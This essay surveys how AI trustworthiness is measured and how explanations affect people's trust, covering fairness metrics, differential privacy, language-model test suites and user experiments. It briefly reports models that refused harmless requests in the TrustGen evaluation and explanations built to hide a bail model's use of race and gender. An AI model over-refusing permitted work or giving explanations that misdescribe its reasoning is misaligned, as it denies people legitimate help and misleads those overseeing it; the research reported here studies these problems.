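If the classifier is right about 864 of 900 patients on the general wards and 76 of 100 on the geriatric ward, its overall accuracy is 94% but its worst-group accuracy is 76%. Someone has to choose the groups, and the measure doesn't cover a group nobody thought of. Small groups can also score low by chance. If a model had a 94% chance of being right about each patient, and testers divided 1,000 patients into twenty groups of 50, the worst group would typically score about 88%.

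Accuracy under perturbed inputs measures robustness. Testers specify small changes that shouldn't affect the right answer, and count a prediction as correct only if it stays correct under all of them:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σ min over z in N(xᵢ) of [f(z) = yᵢ]

N(xᵢ) contains case i and every permitted variation of it, f is the model, and the bracket equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. The hospital might let each blood pressure reading vary by up to five units, because two nurses' readings can easily differ by that much. If this makes 50 of the 940 correct predictions wrong, robust accuracy is 89%. Lipton points to image classifiers that scored well on ordinary test photographs but failed on copies with changes too small for a person to see. Attackers look for such changes. Images have far too many variations to try them all, so testers have to search for harmful ones,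 and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that none exist.

Fairness has many measures. A well-known one, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016, is equalised odds. It requires a model to treat ill people alike in every group, and healthy people alike in every group:

P(flagged | ill, group A) = P(flagged | ill, group B)

P(flagged | healthy, group A) = P(flagged | healthy, group B)

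Testers can report the larger of the two gaps. If the classifier flags 85% of ill men, 75% of ill women, and 5% of healthy people of each sex, the gaps are 10 and 0 percentage points, so testers would report 10.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what anyone can learn from a model about a person in its training data. A training procedure M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible models,

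P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The probabilities come from random noise that the developers add during training. At ε = 0.1, including a patient's record can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely, so someone who sees the finished classifier can hardly tell whether that patient was in the data. At ε = 5 the factor is about 148, so the guarantee is very weak. The guarantee applies to the training procedure and rests on a mathematical proof about the noise. Tests on a finished model can reveal a leak but can't establish that the guarantee holds.

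### Criteria without an accepted measure

In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that exact definitions had allowed research on fairness and privacy to flourish, but that many other criteria had no such definitions. In 2021 Roszel and colleagues reported that researchers had struggled to write guidelines for adequate human control, and that no known tool helped developers align a system with human values. They also thought that any measure of explainability would have to vary with the user, and Gleicher's question about who must understand what would suggest the same.

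For AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions of their own, Raza and colleagues propose measuring human oversight partly by confirmation gating, meaning whether an agent waits for a person's approval before acting. This can be counted, but it captures only part of oversight, because an agent would score perfectly even if the person approved every request without reading it.

By contrast, researchers agree on how to measure causality. They change the input in the real world and see what happens, but that experiment can be unethical, as in the pneumonia case. For societal well-being, there is no agreed quantity to measure. The European Commission asks that AI benefit all human beings, including future generations, but no experiment can settle how to weigh a benefit to one generation against harm to another.

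For requirements like these, the Commission's expert group published a self-assessment checklist in 2020. A checklist makes developers consider questions they might have skipped, but two honest companies can answer differently about the same system. Fairness has too many measures, and there is no agreement on which to use. NIST adds that a system whose predictions are balanced across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities, which none of the usual formulas measures.

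### Conflicts among criteria

Two reasonable definitions of fairness can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose half of the patients in group A have a condition, compared with a fifth of those in group B. The hospital wants a "high risk" label to mean the same thing in both groups, so it requires that 80% of flagged patients be true cases. It also requires the classifier to miss no more than 20% of true cases in either group. The counts for 1,000 patients from each group, with both figures at exactly these values, follow by arithmetic:

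| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases flagged (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| All patients flagged (of whom 80% are true cases) | 500 | 200 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| Healthy patients | 500 | 800 |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 5% |

A healthy person in group A is four times as likely to receive a false alarm. No cleverer algorithm could avoid this, because the base rate p, which is the share of the group with the condition, fixes the result once the other two figures are set:

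false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

Here v is the share of flagged patients who are true cases and m is the share of true cases missed. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2016. If the hospital requires a 20% false alarm rate in both groups and the classifier still misses 20% of cases, it will flag 160 healthy people in group B along with 160 true cases, so a "high risk" label in that group will be right only half the time. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the classifier entirely avoids one kind of error, either false alarms or missed cases.

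In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending, had wrongly rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a high rating was about equally likely to be correct for either group. Both statements could be true because the two groups reoffended at different rates in the data. Deciding which kind of equality matters more requires a judgement about who should bear the harm from errors, which better data can't settle.

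Other conflicts depend on the circumstances. To calculate equalised odds by race, a hospital must know each patient's race, which it might prefer not to record, to protect privacy. Differential privacy limits the influence of each record, so a model may learn less about groups with few records. NIST warns that when data are sparse, privacy techniques can reduce accuracy and so affect fairness. Explanations can also threaten privacy. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) cites studies in which attackers used explanations to recover private information or to copy the model.

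Scores on different criteria can also diverge when developers change a model for an unrelated reason. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) examined a pruned version of Google's Gemma language model, in which many of the weights had been set to zero to reduce the computing power it needs.

| | Original | One pruned version |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 82.2% | 74.9% |
| Privacy | 60.1% | 52.7% |
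| Robustness | 68.9% | 63.6% |
| Fairness | 44.7% | 54.5% |
| Average | 64.0% | 61.4% |

The average falls by less than three points, while the four scores behind it each change by five to ten. The gain in fairness may be a fluke, since fairness fell in the four other pruned versions. Even if it is, the example shows that an average can stay fairly stable while its component scores change much more.

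### Trust scores for single predictions

Averages over a test set are of little use to a doctor deciding about one patient, so some researchers have tried to give each prediction its own trust score. *How Much Can We Really Trust You?* (2020) introduced question-answer trust, which depends on whether the model was right and how confident it was. In the simple form described in The Next Web's *These new metrics help grade AI models’ trustworthiness* (2020), a prediction made with confidence c scores c if it is correct and 1 − c if it is wrong. A wrong prediction therefore scores close to 0 if the model's confidence was high and close to 1 if it was very low.

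The researchers combined these scores by type of answer and found that one image classifier deserved trust on teapots and school buses but not on screens and monitors. They then summarised the results in a single NetTrustScore. The breakdown by type is useful, but the score rewards the overconfidence it was meant to penalise. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time about a certain kind of case. If it reports 70% confidence, its average score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it reports 100% confidence every time, its average rises to 0.70. The much older Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, avoids this problem. Lower is better, and the model gets 0.21 when it reports 70% confidence and 0.30 when it reports 100%.

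Question-answer trust also requires the correct answer, so it can't help with a patient whose outcome nobody knows yet. Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *TRUST*, propose a score that can. They take an image x that the classifier has labelled ŷ and look for a small change Δx that would make the classifier almost certain of that label, by minimising

L(x + Δx, ŷ) + λ × ‖Δx‖₁

The first term is large when the classifier is unsure of ŷ, and the second penalises large changes to the image, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. They then compare the classifier's internal representations of the original and altered images. If the two are close, the original was already a typical example of its class and gets a high score.

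A score of this kind is useful if accuracy rises when people discard the lowest-scoring predictions. Harikumar and Rana tested several earlier methods this way on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs. With LogitNorm, accuracy rose from 94.4% on all the photographs to 99.95% on the highest-scoring fifth. With ViM, it rose only from 92.1% to 92.7%, so the scores barely separated correct predictions from wrong ones. They report that their own method beats the conventional ones on summary measures of how well the scores separate the two.

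However, a prediction about a patient who is typical of the training data can still be wrong if the data is faulty. Pneumonia patients with asthma were ordinary in the old hospital records, so a score based on typicality would probably have made the dangerous predictions about them look reliable. Such a score is useful for identifying unusual patients, but a doctor who reads a high score as general approval will be misled.

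### Test suites for language models

Language models do so many things that any single measure covers little of their behaviour. Researchers have therefore built suites of tests that cover several criteria. DecodingTrust (2023) scored OpenAI's GPT models on eight criteria. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of workshops on trustworthy language processing, describes DecodingTrust as one of the first broad evaluations of proprietary models. TrustLLM (2024) scored 16 models on six criteria: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. It also named transparency and accountability as parts of trustworthiness but did not score them.

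Those models and the fixed sets of questions are now long out of date. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in the training data of later models. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces TrustGen, a system built to avoid this. One part of the system collects fresh material, for example by browsing the web. Another turns it into test cases, and a third rewrites the cases in different forms so that a model's score doesn't depend on one choice of wording. However, scores from different dates come from different questions, so a change in score may reflect the test as well as the model.

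Huang and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did fairly well, and that some open models matched or beat the leading proprietary ones. They also found that some models were so cautious that they refused harmless requests. A suite that measured only safety would have counted those refusals as successes. They warn that a high score doesn't mean a model is trustworthy in every context.

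More capable models don't automatically score better on these criteria. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on models that write out reasoning before they answer. Reasoning can reduce false statements and help models detect harmful content, but the most advanced reasoning models were often at least as vulnerable as others in safety, robustness and privacy. *TrustLDM* (2026) cites a similar finding about open models and presents a test suite for language diffusion models, which don't write text strictly from left to right as most language models do. Its designers argue that a new way of generating text may bring risks that existing tests miss.

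The test suites of 2025 have largely settled on the same core criteria. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which tests models that handle images as well as text, uses truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy, and so do Wang and colleagues. Researchers can write questions for these criteria and count the answers. The suites have mostly dropped accountability, human control and effects on society, which the European guidelines give equal standing, so a company could score highest on every suite without giving its users a way to complain.

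### Weighted scores and the choice of weights

A buyer choosing one model has to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses. The simplest method is a weighted average, Σ w_c × x_c, where x_c is the score on criterion c and the weights w_c add up to 1. Steinle applied different weights to the DecodingTrust scores. The last column below is the unweighted average of the eight scores.

| Model | Robustness weighted most | Freedom from toxic output weighted most | All eight equal |
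|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023 version) | **71.9** | 63.6 | 69.2 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023 version) | 71.8 | 67.4 | 72.5 |
| Llama 2 (smallest chat version) | 69.7 | **75.8** | **74.7** |

GPT-4 comes first in one column and last in the other two, although the models are the same in all three. Critics object that an overall score like this presents a value judgement as a measurement. A reader who sees only "71.9" can't tell that someone decided robustness should count for 60% of the total.

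Choosing equal weights is still a judgement. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a test suite for robots and other physical agents, has 22 adjustable weights and sets them equal within each group as a "neutral default". But the effect of equal weights depends on how the designers divided up the criteria. DecodingTrust has three separate scores for robustness, so a plain average counts robustness three times. Merging the three into one score before averaging would increase Llama 2's lead over GPT-4 from 5.5 points to 12.6.

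Steinle draws thousands of sets of weights at random and records how often each model comes first. Users who care more about privacy can make high privacy weights more likely. The resulting percentages have a clear meaning, but some are odd. On the TrustLLM scores, Baidu's ERNIE came second of 21 models by average but got 0% because it never came first in a draw. Open Assistant came 17th by average but got about 10%, mainly because it was strong on fairness. Steinle acknowledges that the method may work against models that often finish second. A consistent runner-up may be the sensible choice for a hospital that can't predict what it will need.

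One way to compare models without weighting the criteria is to discard only those that another model beats on every criterion. This removed one of the eight models in DecodingTrust and at most 10 of the 21 in TrustLLM, leaving seven and at least 11 to choose from.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that any weighted average that gives every criterion some weight can also rank one system above another that does better on the most important criterion. With four equally weighted criteria, a classifier that scores 100 on three and 0 on finding emergencies averages 75, while one that scores 70 on all four averages 70. The paper concludes that an average may be used to rank systems that already meet the essential requirements, but should not be used to decide whether they meet them.

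Newer frameworks try to build in such requirements. *AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten scores for AI agents into a total out of 100, but caps the total at 30 if any of three critical scores, such as security, is 29.9 or lower. Raza and colleagues report eight separate results instead of a single score, and allow a weighted summary only if its users declare and justify the weights beforehand. They also give a system the lowest safety grade if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe.

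Limits like these prevent a good average from hiding a serious failure, but they also involve value judgements. Raza and colleagues' override does not apply to an agent that behaves unsafely 19% of the time, though few hospitals would accept one. *AgentAudit*'s designers say that their weights still need calibrating against evidence, and Raza and colleagues have yet to validate their framework in real use. Evidence could show how much harm tends to follow from a given security score, but deciding how much harm is acceptable would still require a value judgement.

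Sometimes the weights hardly matter. *DMind Benchmark* (2025), which tests language models on blockchain technology, ranked 31 models under six ways of combining the results, and the ranks shifted only slightly. This is probably because a model that does well on one part of the subject tends to do well on the others. Weights matter most when improving on one criterion means getting worse on another, which is common among criteria for trust. *EmbodiedGovBench* sensibly recommends ranking the systems under at least three sets of weights and reporting any whose rank changes.

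The objection is therefore strong against a published score with undisclosed or default weights, but weaker against weighting itself. A hospital that buys a classifier makes the trade-off anyway, and if it writes down the weights, patients can at least dispute them. NIST similarly says that measuring a trade-off doesn't show how to resolve it, and asks organisations to resolve it openly and give their reasons.

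### Whether every criterion can become a test

Shen's case for behavioural testing would be very strong if people could measure every criterion. The hospital would set minimum levels for calibration, worst-group accuracy, robustness and fairness, run the tests, and trust the classifier if it passed. People would still have to argue about the levels, but nobody would need to understand how the classifier works.

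A buyer can't confirm a guarantee of differential privacy by running the finished model, even with unlimited choice of inputs, because the guarantee depends on the noise added during training. The buyer needs to inspect the training procedure or trust someone who has. Accountability can't be established by testing the model or reading its parameters, and requires an audit of the organisation. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, lay out such an audit for developers and outside assessors. For each of six areas, including fairness, reliability and human control, the assessors first establish how much protection the use requires. Software that screens job applications, for example, has to meet stricter demands on fairness than software that inspects car bodies. The assessors then analyse the risks, set criteria, examine what the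 developers have done, and reach an overall judgement.

The harder cases are faults in the model itself that nobody has managed to define. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that developers may be unable to list every test that a partly self-driving car should pass, or every way in which a credit score could discriminate. They suggest that if the system can explain its reasoning, people can judge whether that reasoning is sound. For example, a loan officer without a formula for fairness might still recognise that an applicant's street name is a bad reason to refuse credit.

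If every criterion that matters has a usable measure, people can decide whether to trust a model by running more tests. Any criterion without one has to be checked another way, and explanations are the main candidate for finding faults inside the model. They can reveal those faults only if they are faithful to the model and their readers notice what is wrong.

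## What experiments show about accuracy, explanations and people's trust

Researchers have tested in many experiments whether people notice when a model is wrong. In most of them, participants receive a model's advice and decide whether to follow it, while the researchers vary what else participants see, such as an accuracy figure or an explanation. The results can show whether the extra information makes people trust the model more. To find out whether it helps people trust the right predictions, researchers must measure separately how often people follow correct and incorrect advice.

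### Trust and discernment

Suppose the hospital's doctors accept 70% of a classifier's labels, whether the labels are right or wrong. The vendor then adds an explanation to each label, and the doctors accept 85% of the right labels and 85% of the wrong ones. They trust the classifier more but are no better at spotting its mistakes. A simple measure of that ability is

discernment = share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted

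The last column of the table gives the results for an explanation that does help the doctors tell right labels from wrong ones. The figures are based on the assumptions that the classifier is right about 80% of patients and that a doctor who rejects a label chooses the opposite one.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 70% | 85% | 90% |
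| Wrong labels accepted | 70% | 85% | 40% |
| Discernment | 0 | 0 | 50 points |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 71% | 84% |

The persuasive explanation improves the doctors' decisions by nine points, but only because the classifier is usually right. They would score even higher, 80%, if they accepted every label without reading anything. If the classifier were right about only 40% of patients, the same explanation would lower their score from 46% to 43%. Better decisions in an experiment are therefore weak evidence that explanations helped anyone judge the advice.

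Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed this problem in earlier research, where explanations had improved people's decisions only in studies in which the AI alone did better than both the people and the best human-AI team. They therefore ran experiments on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants, who judged the sentiment of reviews or answered law school admission questions. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, as in the middle column of the table.

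### Stated and observed accuracy

Accuracy figures also affect trust. For *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach recruited 1,994 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant predicted whether 40 speed daters would want to see their partner again. After each prediction, they saw a model's answer and could change their own.

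Some participants saw no accuracy figure, while others read that the model had scored 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier cases. Everyone saw the same predictions, so only the figure could explain any difference in trust between these groups. Halfway through, participants saw how accurate they and the model had been on the first 20 cases. The model's score was always 80%.

One of the researchers' measures of trust was the switch fraction:

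switch fraction = (cases where a person changes to the model's answer) / (cases where the person first disagreed with it)

If someone disagrees with the model on 6 of 20 cases and then switches to the model's answer on 2 of them, their switch fraction is 33%. They end up agreeing with the model on 16 cases (80%), but they had reached the same answer by themselves on 14 of those.

Before a halfway screen showed people the model's score on the first 20 cases, they followed the model more when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than when it was lower or missing. Stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in the switch fraction before that screen and 1.4% after it.

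In a second experiment, with 757 people, the stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the model got either 55% or all of the first 20 cases right. The stated accuracy still affected people who had seen the model get every case right, but it had no detectable effect on those who had seen it get 55% right. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied the observed accuracy while keeping the later predictions the same for everyone. People followed the model more if it had done better earlier, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

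These reactions are fairly sensible. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would get 16 or fewer of 20 cases right about 13% of the time, so an observed accuracy of 80% is only weak evidence against the stated figure. It would get 11 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 attempts, so people who saw 55% had good reason to disregard a claim of 90%.

People sometimes misread accuracy figures. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of deception detection, reports that people trusted a machine's predictions more when told it was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, than when given no figure. Explaining the figure as a frequency removed almost all of the effect. Yin and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between a stated accuracy of 60% and no figure, so the 2018 result may depend on the task or the wording.

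### Feedback compared with explanations

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues directly compared explanations with evidence of performance in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021; final version 2024). In two experiments, with 800 and 711 people, participants estimated the chance that a speed-dating couple would want a second date, saw the estimate of a model with about 79% accuracy, and could then revise their own.

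Some participants also saw a chart of the facts that mattered most to the model, either overall or for that particular couple. Some learned after each case what the couple had actually decided, which the researchers call outcome feedback. The measure of trust was

weight of advice = (initial estimate − final estimate) / (initial estimate − model's estimate)

If someone first estimates 40%, sees the model's estimate of 80% and settles on 60%, the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 for a person who ignores the model and 1 for a person who adopts its estimate. The table gives the effects on this weight in standard deviations, estimated as the midpoints of the published 95% intervals.

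| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) |
| Chart of what matters overall | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) |
| Chart of what mattered for this couple | 0.13 (−0.004 to 0.27) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) |

Ahn and colleagues conclude that feedback reliably raises trust and that explanations do not. But all four estimates for explanations are positive, and the intervals are consistent with a modest effect. The claim that explanations matter less than feedback is better supported than the claim that they don't matter at all.

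Feedback improved people's accuracy much less than it improved their trust. It reduced the average error by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, though the second reduction could be due to chance. Explanations had no detectable effect on error in either experiment.

This may be partly because feedback made people's use of the advice more extreme. The share of estimates that went past the model's own (for example, from 40% to 90% when the model's estimate was 80%) rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from the model's estimate rose from 3% to 7%. People were especially likely to go against the model after following it and finding that their own first guess had been better, although a single failure is weak evidence against a model that is right 79% of the time.

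### Visible models and missed mistakes

If a chart of important facts does little to improve people's decisions, a model they can read completely might help more. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

In the first experiment, the model used either two facts about each apartment or eight. Some people could see its formula, while others saw only its predictions. The two-fact version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted a fixed amount. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction in nearly every case, so people differed only in what they could see of the model.

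People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so by that test they understood it. But they did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, even though everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it counted every bathroom at full value, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't, and the researchers investigated why in later experiments.

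| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled to the US median | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before they met the model | No detectable difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Worse without the warning, no detectable difference with it |

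Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people shown the formula missed how odd the apartment was because they had so many numbers to read. The fourth experiment supports this, because one sentence pointing out the unusual combination of rooms removed the disadvantage. The third is also consistent with it, since people who had already priced the apartment themselves had more reason to notice its bathrooms. But they also saw their own earlier estimate while making the final one, which may have kept them from moving too close to the model's.

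The researchers designed the trick apartments after reading the formula and seeing that it valued bathrooms too highly. The visible model helped people who were looking for faults and had time to think about what each number implied, but it distracted people who had to price one apartment after another. A hospital might reasonably ask a specialist to inspect a readable classifier before buying it, and still hide the formula from doctors on a busy ward unless they ask to see it.

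### Explanations that mislead

In the apartment experiments, people saw accurate information about the model, but explanations with poor fidelity can also raise trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compares classifiers that were right 3%, 76% and 97% of the time. The classifiers' accuracy affected people's trust more than the fidelity of the explanations did. For the most accurate classifier, average self-reported trust was 2.7 whether the explanations had high or low fidelity.

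In 2020 Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed how someone could use misleading explanations to make people trust a model. They used a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender. They built explanations that closely matched the model's outputs but mentioned neither, using other facts correlated with both instead. People with legal knowledge were far more willing to trust the model after reading these explanations than after reading ones that revealed its use of race and gender.

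Those readers were sensible judges of the reasoning they saw, since they objected when it included race and gender. But they could not tell from the explanation alone that it misdescribed the model, so they needed someone to test its fidelity.

### What the meta-analysis can show

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combines the results of 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. The average correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it was 0.196, with a 95% interval from 0.174 to 0.218. The square of 0.196 is about 0.04, so in a typical study explainability would account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust.

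The narrow interval describes the average and is a poor guide to what to expect from any one system. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences and the rest is chance. Their figures imply that the true correlation in most settings lies between about 0.01 and 0.38, so explanations may be much more strongly linked to trust in some settings than in others.

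The meta-analysis can't show whether the trust was warranted, because it measures how much people trusted a system, not whether they trusted it when it was right. An explanation that raised acceptance of both right and wrong labels from 70% to 85% would produce a positive correlation, as would Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanations.

Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. When the same people also rate a system's explanations, those who like the system may rate both its explanations and their trust in it highly. Part of the correlation could therefore come from general approval rather than from explanations increasing trust.

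### Explanations written by language models

The studies in the meta-analysis mostly concern older kinds of AI, whose explanations were often charts or lists of important facts. Language models can instead generate fluent arguments for an answer. In a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, such explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers to general knowledge questions.

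Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but would struggle to check the answer. Each participant saw eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek's R1 model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgement.

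Of five groups of 25 people, one saw only the model's answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, and arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment (points) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
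| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full written reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. They also told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments on both sides. These figures don't support the sharp contrast in the paper's conclusion that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right from wrong answers.

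The paper's introduction also states that explanations significantly increased false trust, defined as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation (47.3%) and lowest in the group that saw both sides (40.9%).

The experiment is also too small to rank the five conditions. With about 200 judgements per group, the difference between 53.8% and 60.4% has a margin of error of about 10 points if every judgement is independent. The margin is probably wider, because each person made eight judgements, which are probably related. Arguments for and against remain promising, since that group accepted the fewest wrong answers, but a larger study could easily rank the conditions differently.

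People rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the model's own reasoning, even though the argument came from another model and played no part in producing the answer. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Confusing reasoning more often accompanied a wrong answer, so people's confusion was useful evidence that the answer was wrong. A company that polished the reasoning until everyone found it helpful might remove that evidence.

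### Checking the evidence

People have a better chance of judging an answer if they can check it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people acted as fact-checkers. Each person saw eight claims, with a language model's verdict on each and its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on, then choose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

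One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, and a third read no real explanation.

| | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Discernment | 36.6 points | 39.3 points | 37.3 points |

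The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the model's verdicts. Their discernment was almost the same, and much better than that of people in Palod's experiment. Participants reported using the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, people clicked on them in only about 10% to 28% of cases.

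Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence kept people from relying too much on the explanations. This is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them. The tasks also differed from Palod's, since reading two short documents about a news claim is easier than solving an entrance exam problem.

Explanations did have one measurable effect on behaviour. In the groups that received them, 55% and 57% of people opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those without. Discernment did not suffer here, possibly because the explanations summarised the evidence well enough. If an explanation misreported its sources, readers who did not open them would not find out.

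### Experts who choose when to delegate

Most of these experiments use paid volunteers who use a model only once. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams over 24 games. The teams chose their AI partners from 16 systems, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and could learn from each game which ones to choose for the next.

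On some questions, teams raced to press a buzzer. An AI partner could answer by itself, and an early wrong answer lost the team points and its turn. The players could silence a partner in advance, so leaving it on meant choosing to let it answer for them without seeing its answer first. Eight of the nine teams scored more points on average by silencing partners than they would have by leaving them all on. But only 9% of their decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, often after the partner had already lost points.

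On other questions, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw suggestions from two AI partners, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the players' first answers and 59.4% for a randomly chosen partner's. The players rarely gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion (1.7%) or missed the chance to replace a wrong answer with a correct one (3.9%).

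The share of missed chances rose to 64.5% when one of the partners repeated the players' own mistake. People tend to treat agreement as confirmation, which is reasonable if the two parties make different errors but dangerous if they have learned the same misconception.

The teams also got better at using their partners. When the two partners disagreed, how often the players picked the correct one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. The players knew the subject, committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and worked with the same systems repeatedly. Any of these could explain why they did so much better than people in other experiments. Gor and colleagues observed the games without varying these conditions, so their study doesn't show which of them mattered.

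### What makes some explanations help

Gor and colleagues also examined which features of an explanation predicted that the AI was right, and which predicted that players would choose its answer. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs of a correct answer. The players responded more to surface features, such as quotations and wording that resembled the question. Tying the answer to specific evidence in the question was the only feature among the top six predictors of both correct answers and players' choices. Explanations that cited particular clues were associated with players abandoning wrong answers 12% more often.

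Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations help people make better decisions only as far as they let people verify the answer. This fits much of the evidence. A player can check whether a clue really points to the suggested answer, and a fact-checker can compare a verdict with a document. The workers who saw a text classifier relying on "Posting" could check it just as easily. By contrast, a student who can't solve a physics problem may be unable to find the faulty step in a page of confidently written algebra.

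Signs that an answer may be wrong can also help when people can't check all of it. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources, or when the explanations contained inconsistencies. The warning about unusual apartments worked similarly, by drawing people's attention to a case where the model was likely to fail. For the hospital's doctors, a warning that "this patient's kidney results are unlike any in the training data" might be more useful than a fluent paragraph on why the patient is at high risk.

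Warnings can also reduce trust in good advice. According to Palod and colleagues, Jessica Bo and colleagues tested several ways to discourage overreliance on language models and found that these reduced reliance on wrong advice without making reliance more appropriate overall. A hospital that judged a warning only by how many wrong labels its doctors rejected would not notice if they had also started rejecting correct ones.

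### Questionnaires, proxy tasks and stakes

These results depend on how the researchers measured trust, and people's answers to questionnaires often don't match their behaviour. In the first apartment experiment, people said they were more confident in the simple visible model than in the complicated hidden one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed the two models equally closely. The difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

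People's answers to a trust questionnaire can also reflect annoyance. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) reports that people who had to correct an image-recognition system trusted it less than people who only watched it. Whether the system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same had no detectable effect on trust. Yin and colleagues, however, found that stated trust and behaviour rose and fell together, perhaps because their participants were shown the model's accuracy as a number.

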